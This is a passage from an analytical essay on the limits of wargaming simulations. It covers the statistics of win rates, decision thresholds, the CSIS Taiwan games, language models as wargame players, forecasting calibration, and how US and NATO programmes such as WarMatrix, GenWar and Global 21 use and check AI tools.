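Davis and Blumenthal recommended treating models less as "answer machines" than as a way to explore and to record knowledge, including knowledge of what is uncertain. They differed somewhat on large models from Bankes, who preferred several small ones, each built for a particular question. They agreed that a model used to inform a decision should be simple enough for the decision-maker to understand, but they also wanted large research models that would hold rival theories of combat, so that researchers could compare and improve them.

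The complaint predates 1991 and persists. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes John Stockfisch, a RAND analyst who in 1975 called for a major shift of talent from building models to basic empirical work. The institute has an interest in that argument because it sells empirical research. Three analysts, Alt, Morey and Larimer, replied in 2018 with an article that the institute describes as partly a rebuttal.

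### What a win rate measures

An exploratory model can easily produce a number that looks like a forecast. Suppose an analyst lets chance into the strait model. Red fires its 600 missiles, each has the same independent chance of getting through, and the strait closes at 80 hits. With that chance set at slightly over 12 per cent, the strait stays open in 800 of 1,000 runs. The standard error, which measures how much this result would typically vary if the analyst repeated the 1,000 runs, is

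√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.013

or about 1.3 percentage points. A briefing might therefore report an 80 per cent chance of success, give or take 3 points. That margin covers only the luck of individual missiles inside the model. The next table shows what happens when the analyst changes the assumption about Blue's defences.

| Chance that each missile gets through | Runs in which the strait stays open |
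|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99% |
| 12% | 83% |
| 14% | 30% |
| 16% | 3% |

With 100,000 runs, the standard error would fall to about 0.13 points. But if the true chance is 14 per cent, the original answer is wrong by 50 points, and adding runs would not correct it.

League and Dawson, who argued for machine players in War on the Rocks, compare this mistake to weighing a steak while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale. A hundred weighings give a very precise figure that is a few ounces too high. They were writing about language models, where every run of one model shares its biases, but the comparison fits a combat model equally well. They write that the user has to calibrate the model against something outside it to find the bias.

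An analyst can turn the table into a probability by deciding how likely each row is. If all four rows are equally likely, the strait stays open about 54 per cent of the time. But the equal weights are the analyst's judgement and don't come from the simulation. The figure also assumes that Red fires its missiles rather than announcing a false minefield.

### Choosing a defence without a forecast

A simulation can help commanders choose even when nobody trusts its overall win rate. Suppose Blue is defending an island and can either put most of its forces on the northern beaches (forward defence) or spread its forces and supplies across the island (dispersed defence). A combat model estimates the chance that each defence holds.

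| Red's action | Forward defence | Dispersed defence |
|---|---|---|
| Northern attack | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Southern attack | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blockade | 0.2 | 0.5 |

In the historical record, 80 per cent of attacks came from the north, 20 per cent came from the south, and nobody tried a blockade. Weighted by that record, the chances of holding are:

Forward: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

Dispersed: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.68

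A planner who treats the record as a forecast would choose forward defence. In *Tools and techniques for developing policies for complex and uncertain systems*, Bankes (2002) criticises this approach of looking for the policy that does best in a single best-estimate model.

Now let q be the chance that Red's action is a blockade, and keep the 80 to 20 split between north and south for the rest. Forward defence leads by 0.12 when Red attacks and trails by 0.30 when Red blockades, so the two are equal when

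0.12 × (1 − q) = 0.30 × q

which gives q = 0.12 ÷ 0.42, or about 29 per cent. Above that, dispersed defence is better.

Commanders can debate this threshold without agreeing on how likely a blockade is. If one puts the chance at 5 per cent and another at 20 per cent, both should choose forward defence. If their estimates are 20 and 40 per cent, the estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, so the disagreement affects the decision. The commanders can then ask for intelligence on Red's ships instead of another thousand simulation runs.

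The threshold also depends on how the chance of an attack is split between north and south. Forward defence is better only if the chance of a northern attack exceeds the chance of a southern attack plus one and a half times the chance of a blockade. It is therefore never better when north and south are equally likely. Even if Red would never land in the south, forward defence is better only if a blockade is less than 40 per cent likely.

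The threshold also depends on how bad each kind of defeat would be. The calculation treats them all as equally bad, but a government might recover from a blockade more easily than from an occupation. If losing to a blockade is half as bad as being occupied, the threshold rises from 29 to about 44 per cent.

Blue can make some choices without estimating how likely Red is to take each action. Suppose a staff officer proposes a third plan, whose chances of holding against Red's three actions are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Dispersed defence does better against all three, so Blue can drop the third plan.

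These conclusions are only as reliable as the chances in the table. Those chances come from a combat model, and analysts need to vary them in the same way. Davis recommends "multiscenario analysis", which repeats the work under different assumptions about how Red thinks.

### Twenty-four games about Taiwan

Readers can treat an exploratory study as a forecast even when its designers do not. *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023) describes a wargame of a Chinese amphibious invasion of Taiwan that CSIS ran 24 times. According to the CSIS summary, the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion "in most scenarios", and Taiwan remained autonomous. The United States and its allies lost tens of thousands of troops, hundreds of aircraft and dozens of ships. China also lost heavily, and Taiwan's economy was in ruins.

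Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) describes scenarios ranging from a quick Chinese defeat to a long stalemate to a Chinese victory. Task & Purpose, by contrast, called CSIS's projected losses "the prediction".

The summary gives no probability that Taiwan would survive, and readers cannot calculate one from the number of victories, because the designers chose the scenarios and how often to play each. Suppose Blue wins three-quarters of its games under favourable assumptions and a quarter under unfavourable ones. If the designers play 16 favourable games and 8 unfavourable ones, Blue wins 14 of the 24. If they play 8 favourable games and 16 unfavourable ones, Blue wins 10. Blue wins most of the games in the first set but not in the second, only because the designers played a different mix of scenarios.

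The finding about losses is more robust because it depends less on this mix. If victory and defeat are both ruinous, a policymaker has a reason to try to prevent the war even without knowing which is more likely. The summary concludes on these grounds that victory is not enough and that the United States should strengthen deterrence.

Planners also cannot learn from invasion games how a blockade would go. CSIS later ran 26 games on that question for *Lights Out?*, again with a wide variety of scenarios. The report found that China could cause serious hardship, especially by attacking Taiwan's energy supply, but that a blockade would create pressures to escalate and could lead to a large war. Blockade games made up 52 per cent of the 50 invasion and blockade games, but that share does not show how likely China is to choose a blockade. The military drills in which China has simulated blockades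 since 2022 are better evidence of that, although a government may also hold drills to intimidate.

### Are games between models wargames?

When language models play both sides, it is less clear what a game's results are about. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat such games as wargames. They say this mistakes a study of human judgement for an optimisation problem, a search for the best reply within a defined set of actions. They are especially concerned with nuclear war, because no two states have fought each other with nuclear weapons and human players are among the few sources of evidence.

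League and Dawson agree that games played only by models reveal more about the models than about how people would fight. But they would extend the definition of a wargame to include the study of any decision-maker, human or not. They expect that teams of people and AI systems may make strategic decisions in future, so it will be worth studying both how the AI systems reason and how far people follow them. They also want designers to judge AI players against human players rather than perfection.

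Much of this dispute is about what to call the game, but a user needs to know whose behaviour the results describe. Suppose Blue's staff will consult a certain language model in a crisis. If the model recommends a strike in 200 of 1,000 test runs, then 20 per cent is a reasonable estimate of how often it would do so in a real crisis, because the test used the actual adviser. Here the standard error of 1.3 points measures uncertainty about how that adviser would behave. The estimate holds only for the same version of the model, the same instructions and a similar briefing, since small changes in the set-up altered the models' behaviour in the crisis experiments. The test also doesn't show whether the president would take the advice.

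If the same model plays the Kremlin, the 20 per cent measures only the model's behaviour. The user needs separate evidence that the model behaves like the Kremlin to learn anything about Russia from it. Panda and Reddie's objection is therefore strongest when a model stands in for a foreign leader and weakest when it plays itself.

In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?*, Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney of RAND reach a similar position from the game designer's point of view. They ask whether the topic is well understood and whether there is an established method for gaming it. They consider AI fairly safe on familiar topics, because designers can check its results against other work. They worry about false precision on unfamiliar topics, above all when AI plays an adversary. They note that a meeting of two people involves four "entities", the two people and the picture each has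 of the other. A human team playing Red works from such a picture, and a machine that imitates Red adds another layer that can be wrong.

By this standard, AI is least trustworthy on new problems, which are the ones sponsors most want help with. An exploratory game can still be useful with these problems if its users treat each result as an idea to investigate.

### The case for prediction

Commanders cannot entirely avoid forecasting. Anyone who chooses forward defence on the figures above is acting as though a blockade is less than 29 per cent likely. The list of three actions also relies on a forecast, because the analyst left out others that seemed too unlikely to matter. An adviser who claims only to explore options may be making forecasts without stating them, so nobody can score their accuracy.

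This objection is correct, but a decision can require a much less exact forecast than a simulation appears to offer. For the island, commanders need to judge only whether the chance of a blockade is above or below 29 per cent. Better forecasting would help them when that judgement is close or disputed.

RAND's Forecasting Initiative breaks a large question into smaller ones that people can answer with a probability and a date. In an example from RAND, officials deciding how to position NATO forces in Poland want to know how likely Russia is to invade a Baltic state by 2027. Forecasters might first estimate how long Russia would need to rebuild its armoured forces after the fighting in Ukraine ends. The initiative combines the forecasts, scores their accuracy and updates them as events unfold. From 2024 to 2026, several thousand people made forecasts on the initiative's own platform, which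 has since closed.

Forecasts of this kind can supply the probabilities that a game does not. Analysts can use games and models to explore what Red might do and how each defence would fare, while forecasters estimate how likely each action is. If the forecasters put the chance of a blockade at 15 per cent, forward defence holds about 71 per cent of the time and dispersed defence about 65 per cent. The forecast could be wrong by more than 10 points without changing the choice. If they put the chance at 27 per cent, an error of 3 points could change the choice, but the two defences would then be so nearly equal that picking the wrong one would barely reduce the chance of holding.

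According to Society Speaks' summary, *Integrating Forecasting with Gaming* (2026), a RAND paper on combining forecasting with gaming aims to strengthen decision-making, learning and strategic assessment in American defence organisations. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman, combines crowd forecasting with scenario planning in a project between RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) likewise presents forecasting as an addition to scenario planning and similar techniques rather than a replacement.

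Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, considered using games for forecasting and listed methods of validation among the matters researchers still had to work out. Combining games with forecasts does not remove that problem. Forecasters who have just watched a vivid game about a blockade may judge a blockade more likely because they can now picture one, so a sponsor should collect forecasts both before and after the game and compare their accuracy.

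### What would earn a model the right to predict?

A forecaster earns trust through a record of forecasts made in advance, and one requirement is that they be well calibrated. In an example from MITRE's *Improving Intelligence Analysis* (2023), a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on 100 days and is well calibrated if it rains on 70 of them. Likewise, if a wargaming model gives Blue an 80 per cent chance of winning, Blue would have to win about 80 of 100 such cases.

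Ten cases would not be enough to test a model's calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model could easily be right seven or nine times in ten forecasts of 80 per cent, because the standard error is about 13 percentage points. With 100 forecasts it falls to 4 points. The cases should also be reasonably independent, so each day of one campaign should not count as a separate success.

A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Suppose it rains on 24 days in 100. A forecaster who says 24 per cent every morning is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster, also calibrated, says 80 per cent on 20 days, of which 16 are wet, and 10 per cent on the other 80, of which 8 are wet. The average Brier penalty is 0.18 for the first and 0.10 for the second. A combat model should likewise have to beat a simple rule, such as assuming that Red will do what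 it did last time.

A rule that always predicts familiar behaviour will be hard to beat on average, because adversaries usually do repeat themselves, but the average can hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a model gives a 90 per cent chance to Red's familiar behaviour in each of 100 cases. Red behaves that way in 88 of the 90 familiar situations and in 2 of the 10 where it has a new option. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, yet it was wrong in 8 of the 10 cases where a planner would most have wanted a warning. Evaluators therefore need to score the unfamiliar cases separately, and to decide which cases those are before they see the results.

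Testing can justify trusting a model's predictions on some questions but not others. Trials can show whether it accurately predicts how much fuel a brigade burns or how long a convoy takes to cross the strait. Narrow forecasting questions with deadlines could test its predictions of decisions, such as whether a country will call up reserves by a given date. There have been too few wars to test predictions of who wins a campaign in the same way, so an 80 per cent win rate still reflects the model's assumptions.

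## How do armed forces use AI in wargames now, and how do they check it?

The American armed forces and NATO have published short accounts of several AI systems that they use, or plan to use, in games with real staffs. Most come from the organisations that built the systems or ran the games. The accounts usually make clear what the AI does, but often not who can overrule it or how it was tested.

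### WarMatrix

In November 2025 the US Air Force asked companies to help build a "digital sandbox" for wargames. It complained that its existing tools were disconnected and outdated and left critical questions about weapons, plans and costs unanswered, according to Military Times' *US Air Force wants AI to power high speed wargaming* (2025). *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that the service wanted AI agents to represent "every entity" in a game and to play against each other, against people or alongside people. According to DefenseScoop (2025), language models would turn a chosen plan into formal orders and transcribe commanders' discussions for later analysis.

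In the request, the U.S. Air Force also asked industry for simulation that would "ideally" run at up to 10,000 times real time. This is a goal, not a measured speed of any system. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants to Transform Its Wargames with AI* instead interpreted the figure as 10,000 simulations for every decision.

WarMatrix is the U.S. Air Force's own AI wargaming system. In January 2026 an Air Force official still called it a concept in development, according to Heckmann (2026), in *Air Force Leveraging AI for Advanced Wargaming*. Two months later the service first used it in a game at GE 26, a two-week event in Virginia with more than 150 participants. Players completed just over six moves, each covering 24 hours of war. The U.S. Air Force's official release, *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026), describes AI as a way to speed up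 analysis while human judgement stays central to planning and adjudication.

A set of briefing slides, U.S. Air Force's *WarMatrix*, describes a larger role for the machine, promising "100% Engagement Adjudication" with outcomes from AFSIM, a government-owned simulator that calculates fights from physical models. The release and the slides could both be right if AFSIM calculates each fight and people decide what the results mean for the campaign. But neither states whether an umpire could overrule AFSIM, or how often one did.

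The slides also claim that WarMatrix cut the time needed to develop a wargame or war plan by 70 to 80 per cent. If the baseline is the 12 to 18 months they give for a traditional game, a game would now take about two and a half to five and a half months. The Air Force does not explain how it measured the saving, and the saving is not evidence that the results are right. The release also credits physics-based modelling with realistic outcomes but includes no comparison with field trials or human umpires' rulings.

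The Air Force calls the current version of WarMatrix a minimum viable product. Its main areas of planned development up to 2032 include logistics, AI-generated plans and games against an AI opponent. Until the logistics work is finished, WarMatrix may handle a missile duel much better than a raid on fuel lorries.

Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the service would use the same AI tools to explore Red's plans and Blue's. Both sides can sensibly share one set of weapons data, but if the tools' standard for a good plan comes from American practice, Red will fight like an American force, as Japan did when students at Newport played it. Niewood recognised that adversaries may think differently and said the service was working with intelligence agencies on the problem.

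Losey reports that he also said the Air Force does not really know how to include the fog of war, the confusion and missing information that commanders face, even for Blue. He suggested that AI "personas" of commanders might help. This would require a model to stay in character, but the language models that played pacifists, sociopaths and invented heads of state did not do so reliably.

### GenWar: orders in plain English

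The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a research centre in Maryland, is developing two related tools for the US government. In GenWar TTX, language models play advisers and enemy leaders in a tabletop exercise, and human players can question them. GenWar Sim connects a language model to the simulator AFSIM. A player describes a move in ordinary English, software turns it into commands for AFSIM, and AFSIM calculates what happens. APL says AI players will also be able to propose and test their own moves.

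This arrangement prevents the language model from declaring on its own that a missile hit. But each move has to be translated into an order the software can run. In the strait, "fire thirty missiles at the convoy" is easy to translate. "Announce that we have mined the channel" works only if someone has built simulated shipowners who hear the announcement and decide whether to sail. Without them, the software can reject the order, pass it to a human umpire or replace it with something it can run, such as actually laying mines. Replacing the order would do the most harm, because both teams would see a believable result for a move that nobody made. APL's public descriptions do not cover such cases.

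APL's Edward White says users could run hundreds of games in days and look for patterns. Kevin Mather, who heads the lab, makes only modest claims for the tools. In a Defense News interview carried by Army Times, he said that "we won't remotely claim that they're making optimal decisions", and that the tools offer "70% to 80% solutions" with less depth than a traditional modelling study. He was using the percentages as a figure of speech, not reporting a test score. In the same article, outside researcher Benjamin Jensen warned that developers had not sufficiently benchmarked the most commonly used models on strategy and statecraft. Neither APL nor Army Times reports a comparison between GenWar's AI leaders and human teams.

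### A language model as NATO's umpire

NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway gave language models more authority over outcomes in Frontlines of Rasputitsa, an experiment it held on 28 November 2025. The models applied the rules, helped players, ran whole factions and wrote scenarios. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases.

In the first phase, AI played the entire game without people. It produced a coherent story but made "critical procedural failures". In the second, people played with AI support, and the AI was better at explaining the rules than at applying them. The organisers then put the rules into a more structured format and tried again. They report that the AI followed the rules significantly better and gave significantly clearer rulings.

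The centre gives no error counts, so outsiders can't judge how large the improvement was. Some of it may have come from practice, if the same people took part in both cooperative phases. The failures in the first phase are the more useful finding for anyone who plans to let AI play both sides. A coherent story makes procedural mistakes harder to notice, and a sponsor who reads only a game's summary would probably miss them.

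If Epstein's expectation about detailed marking guides is right and applies to wargames, the structured rules in the centre's third phase could also have made the umpire worse at handling new tactics, even as it followed the rules better. The experiment was not designed to detect this.

### The Mindgame tournament

The US Marine Corps is letting people try to beat an AI-controlled Red. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes an online contest open to military personnel, government civilians and defence contractors, with scenarios that include drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The company Strategy Robot built the AI player, which combines strategic reasoning with computational game theory. The Marine Corps says the AI player is unscripted and adapts during the game. The simulation software, Command Professional Edition, calculates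 the results of moves, and a language model helps the human players review their games afterwards.

The organisers scheduled the tournament for 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, so final results are not yet available. The announcement calls the AI "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for artificial intelligence, so the term does not indicate how well the AI plays.

Mindgame could become a good test of exploitability, because its prizes give many people a reason to look for weaknesses over four months. A single win rate would leave out much of that evidence. If humans won 30 per cent of games in December and 70 per cent in March, they might have become better commanders or found a trick. The organisers could tell which by teaching the suspected trick to newcomers and checking whether they also start to win.

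### What the Naval War College learned from Global 21

Compton and colleagues published the most detailed of these accounts in November 2026, after the Naval War College ran Global 21, the largest wargame in its history. The game ran 20 hours a day for nine days. All three worked on wargaming at the college, and one directed the game while another was its lead analyst, so the account is not an independent evaluation. However, much of it is unflattering to the college's choices, which makes it more believable than a launch announcement.

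The new tools for finding and tracking ships, called Virtual Wizard, needed exact courses, speeds and timings, which senior commanders in a game of this kind do not normally choose. The designers therefore had a few players on each side make minute-by-minute decisions within the commanders' orders. Analysts then had to keep track of which decisions came from the commanders and which from these deputies.

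Analysts used AI separately to search the game's records during play. Their main tool was MAGE, a system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute. (WarMatrix also includes a tool called MAGE, apparently the same one.) The analysts uploaded notes and data, kept MAGE's findings apart from their own, and then compared the two.

The AI tools described events well but did not reliably pick out the ones that mattered. For example, the loss of one ship may matter little at first but prove decisive three turns later if no other ship could detect submarines. A tool can summarise both turns correctly without connecting them. The records made this harder because adjudicators reporting the same fight used different names for the same ship, and a single decision might be spread across a slide, a spreadsheet and somebody's notes.

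This weakness matters especially when an adversary acts in unfamiliar ways. An analyst who relies on an AI summary may never learn of an odd move Red made on the second day if its importance became clear only on the fifth. Compton and colleagues recommend using one identifier for each unit and keeping a timed record of every decision, with the player's reasons and the result. Both steps would help human analysts immediately and make tests of future AI tools fairer. Compton and colleagues do not report how many important decisions the tools missed, and their findings apply only to the tools available on a secure network and the data they supplied.

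Two of the three had warned about such technology before the game. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) argued that more technology does not make a game more rigorous. The table compares their earlier views with the conclusions from Global 21.

| Subject | View in June 2025 | Conclusion after Global 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Working out which sensors detect which ships | A good use of models, because physics largely decides the answer | Detection results improved, but at a high cost in staff, computers and space |
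| Searching the game's records | AI could find patterns and themes faster than people | AI described events well but often could not judge their importance |
| Using models to rule on fights | People may accept a precise answer without question | Models need experts who can tell whether an answer makes sense |
| Effect on the game itself | Players may try to beat the machine instead of the adversary | Designers may shape turns and orders around what the models can process |

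Global 21 supported the earlier advice about sensors. The AI analysis was disappointing, given that the 2025 article had listed it among the promising uses. The game did not measure whether people trusted the models too much, so that warning remains plausible but untested here.

The danger in the last row applies directly to new tactics. If players have to enter every order in a form that the model accepts, a move that doesn't fit may be lost before any umpire sees it. Readers of the final record could then conclude that nobody had thought of it.

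### Who checks the models?

American defence policy separates three checks on a simulation. Verification establishes that the software does what its designers intended. Validation establishes that it represents the real world well enough for a particular use. Accreditation is an official decision to accept it for that use. A simulator can therefore be valid for modelling missile flight but not an admiral's choices, and a label such as "physics-based" supports only its use for missile flight.

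The Naval War College checks some of its numbers by bringing military and scientific experts together before a game to agree on the likely results of common fights. Umpires then look up the agreed results during play. Compton and colleagues suggested in 2025 that simulations could contribute to such tables in advance, which would give experts time to question them. After Global 21, the college's team said that wargamers cannot validate models by themselves. The team wants the communities that own the weapons and write the tactics to keep the models up to date.

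That division of work works better for modeling Blue's forces than Red's. The officers who write American submarine tactics can correct a model of an American submarine. Nobody on Blue's side writes Red's tactics, so the nearest substitutes are intelligence analysts, who have to infer those tactics from drills, documents and past wars.

Checking also becomes more important as the tools become easier to use. Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* says one benefit is that even novices can run detailed simulations without technical knowledge. Novices may ask good questions that specialists overlook, but they will have trouble noticing when an answer depends on a bad assumption.

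### What faster simulation changes

At 10,000 times real time, a simulator would complete a 24-hour move in about nine seconds, and the six or so moves at GE 26 in about a minute. The game lasted two weeks because people need time to plan, argue and write orders, so faster software can shorten such a game only a little unless it also replaces the people.

However, a single simulator at that speed could run a 30-day campaign about 167 times in a 12-hour night. If the staff used all those runs on one set of assumptions, they could estimate Blue's chance of winning under that set to within about eight percentage points. They could instead pick seven yes-or-no assumptions, such as whether Red disperses its forces or an ally closes its airfields, and run each of the 128 combinations once. Each assumption would be true in 64 runs and false in 64. A difference of less than about 18 points in Blue's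 win rate between the two groups could easily be luck, but an assumption that changed Blue's chance of winning by 40 points would stand out.

The second method uses fewer runs and gives the staff far more to discuss, but it still covers only the seven assumptions that someone listed. Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that thousands of runs give a better picture of all the likely outcomes, but they can show only outcomes that the model and its inputs allow.

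If AI players replace people, a sponsor can run hundreds of complete games, but Red's ideas may come from the same program in every one. It might be better for a human red team to spend the day inventing ten plans and for a simulator to test each one against many Blue responses overnight. This would keep the variety that people bring and show which plans merit more work.

Global 21 was much slower than this. Compton and colleagues report that its detailed simulations took a long time to process and needed human decisions while they ran, which disrupted the usual rhythm of turns. Staff also had to check the outputs and resolve unexpected results before play could continue.

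A faster simulator will not speed up that checking. An expert who needs ten minutes to work out why a run ended strangely can examine 48 runs in an eight-hour day, or about 0.5 per cent of 10,000. The staff will have to choose which runs to examine, and may be tempted to discard those that look like errors. They should inspect some of the strangest runs as well as a random sample, because a real surprise from Red may at first look like a software fault.
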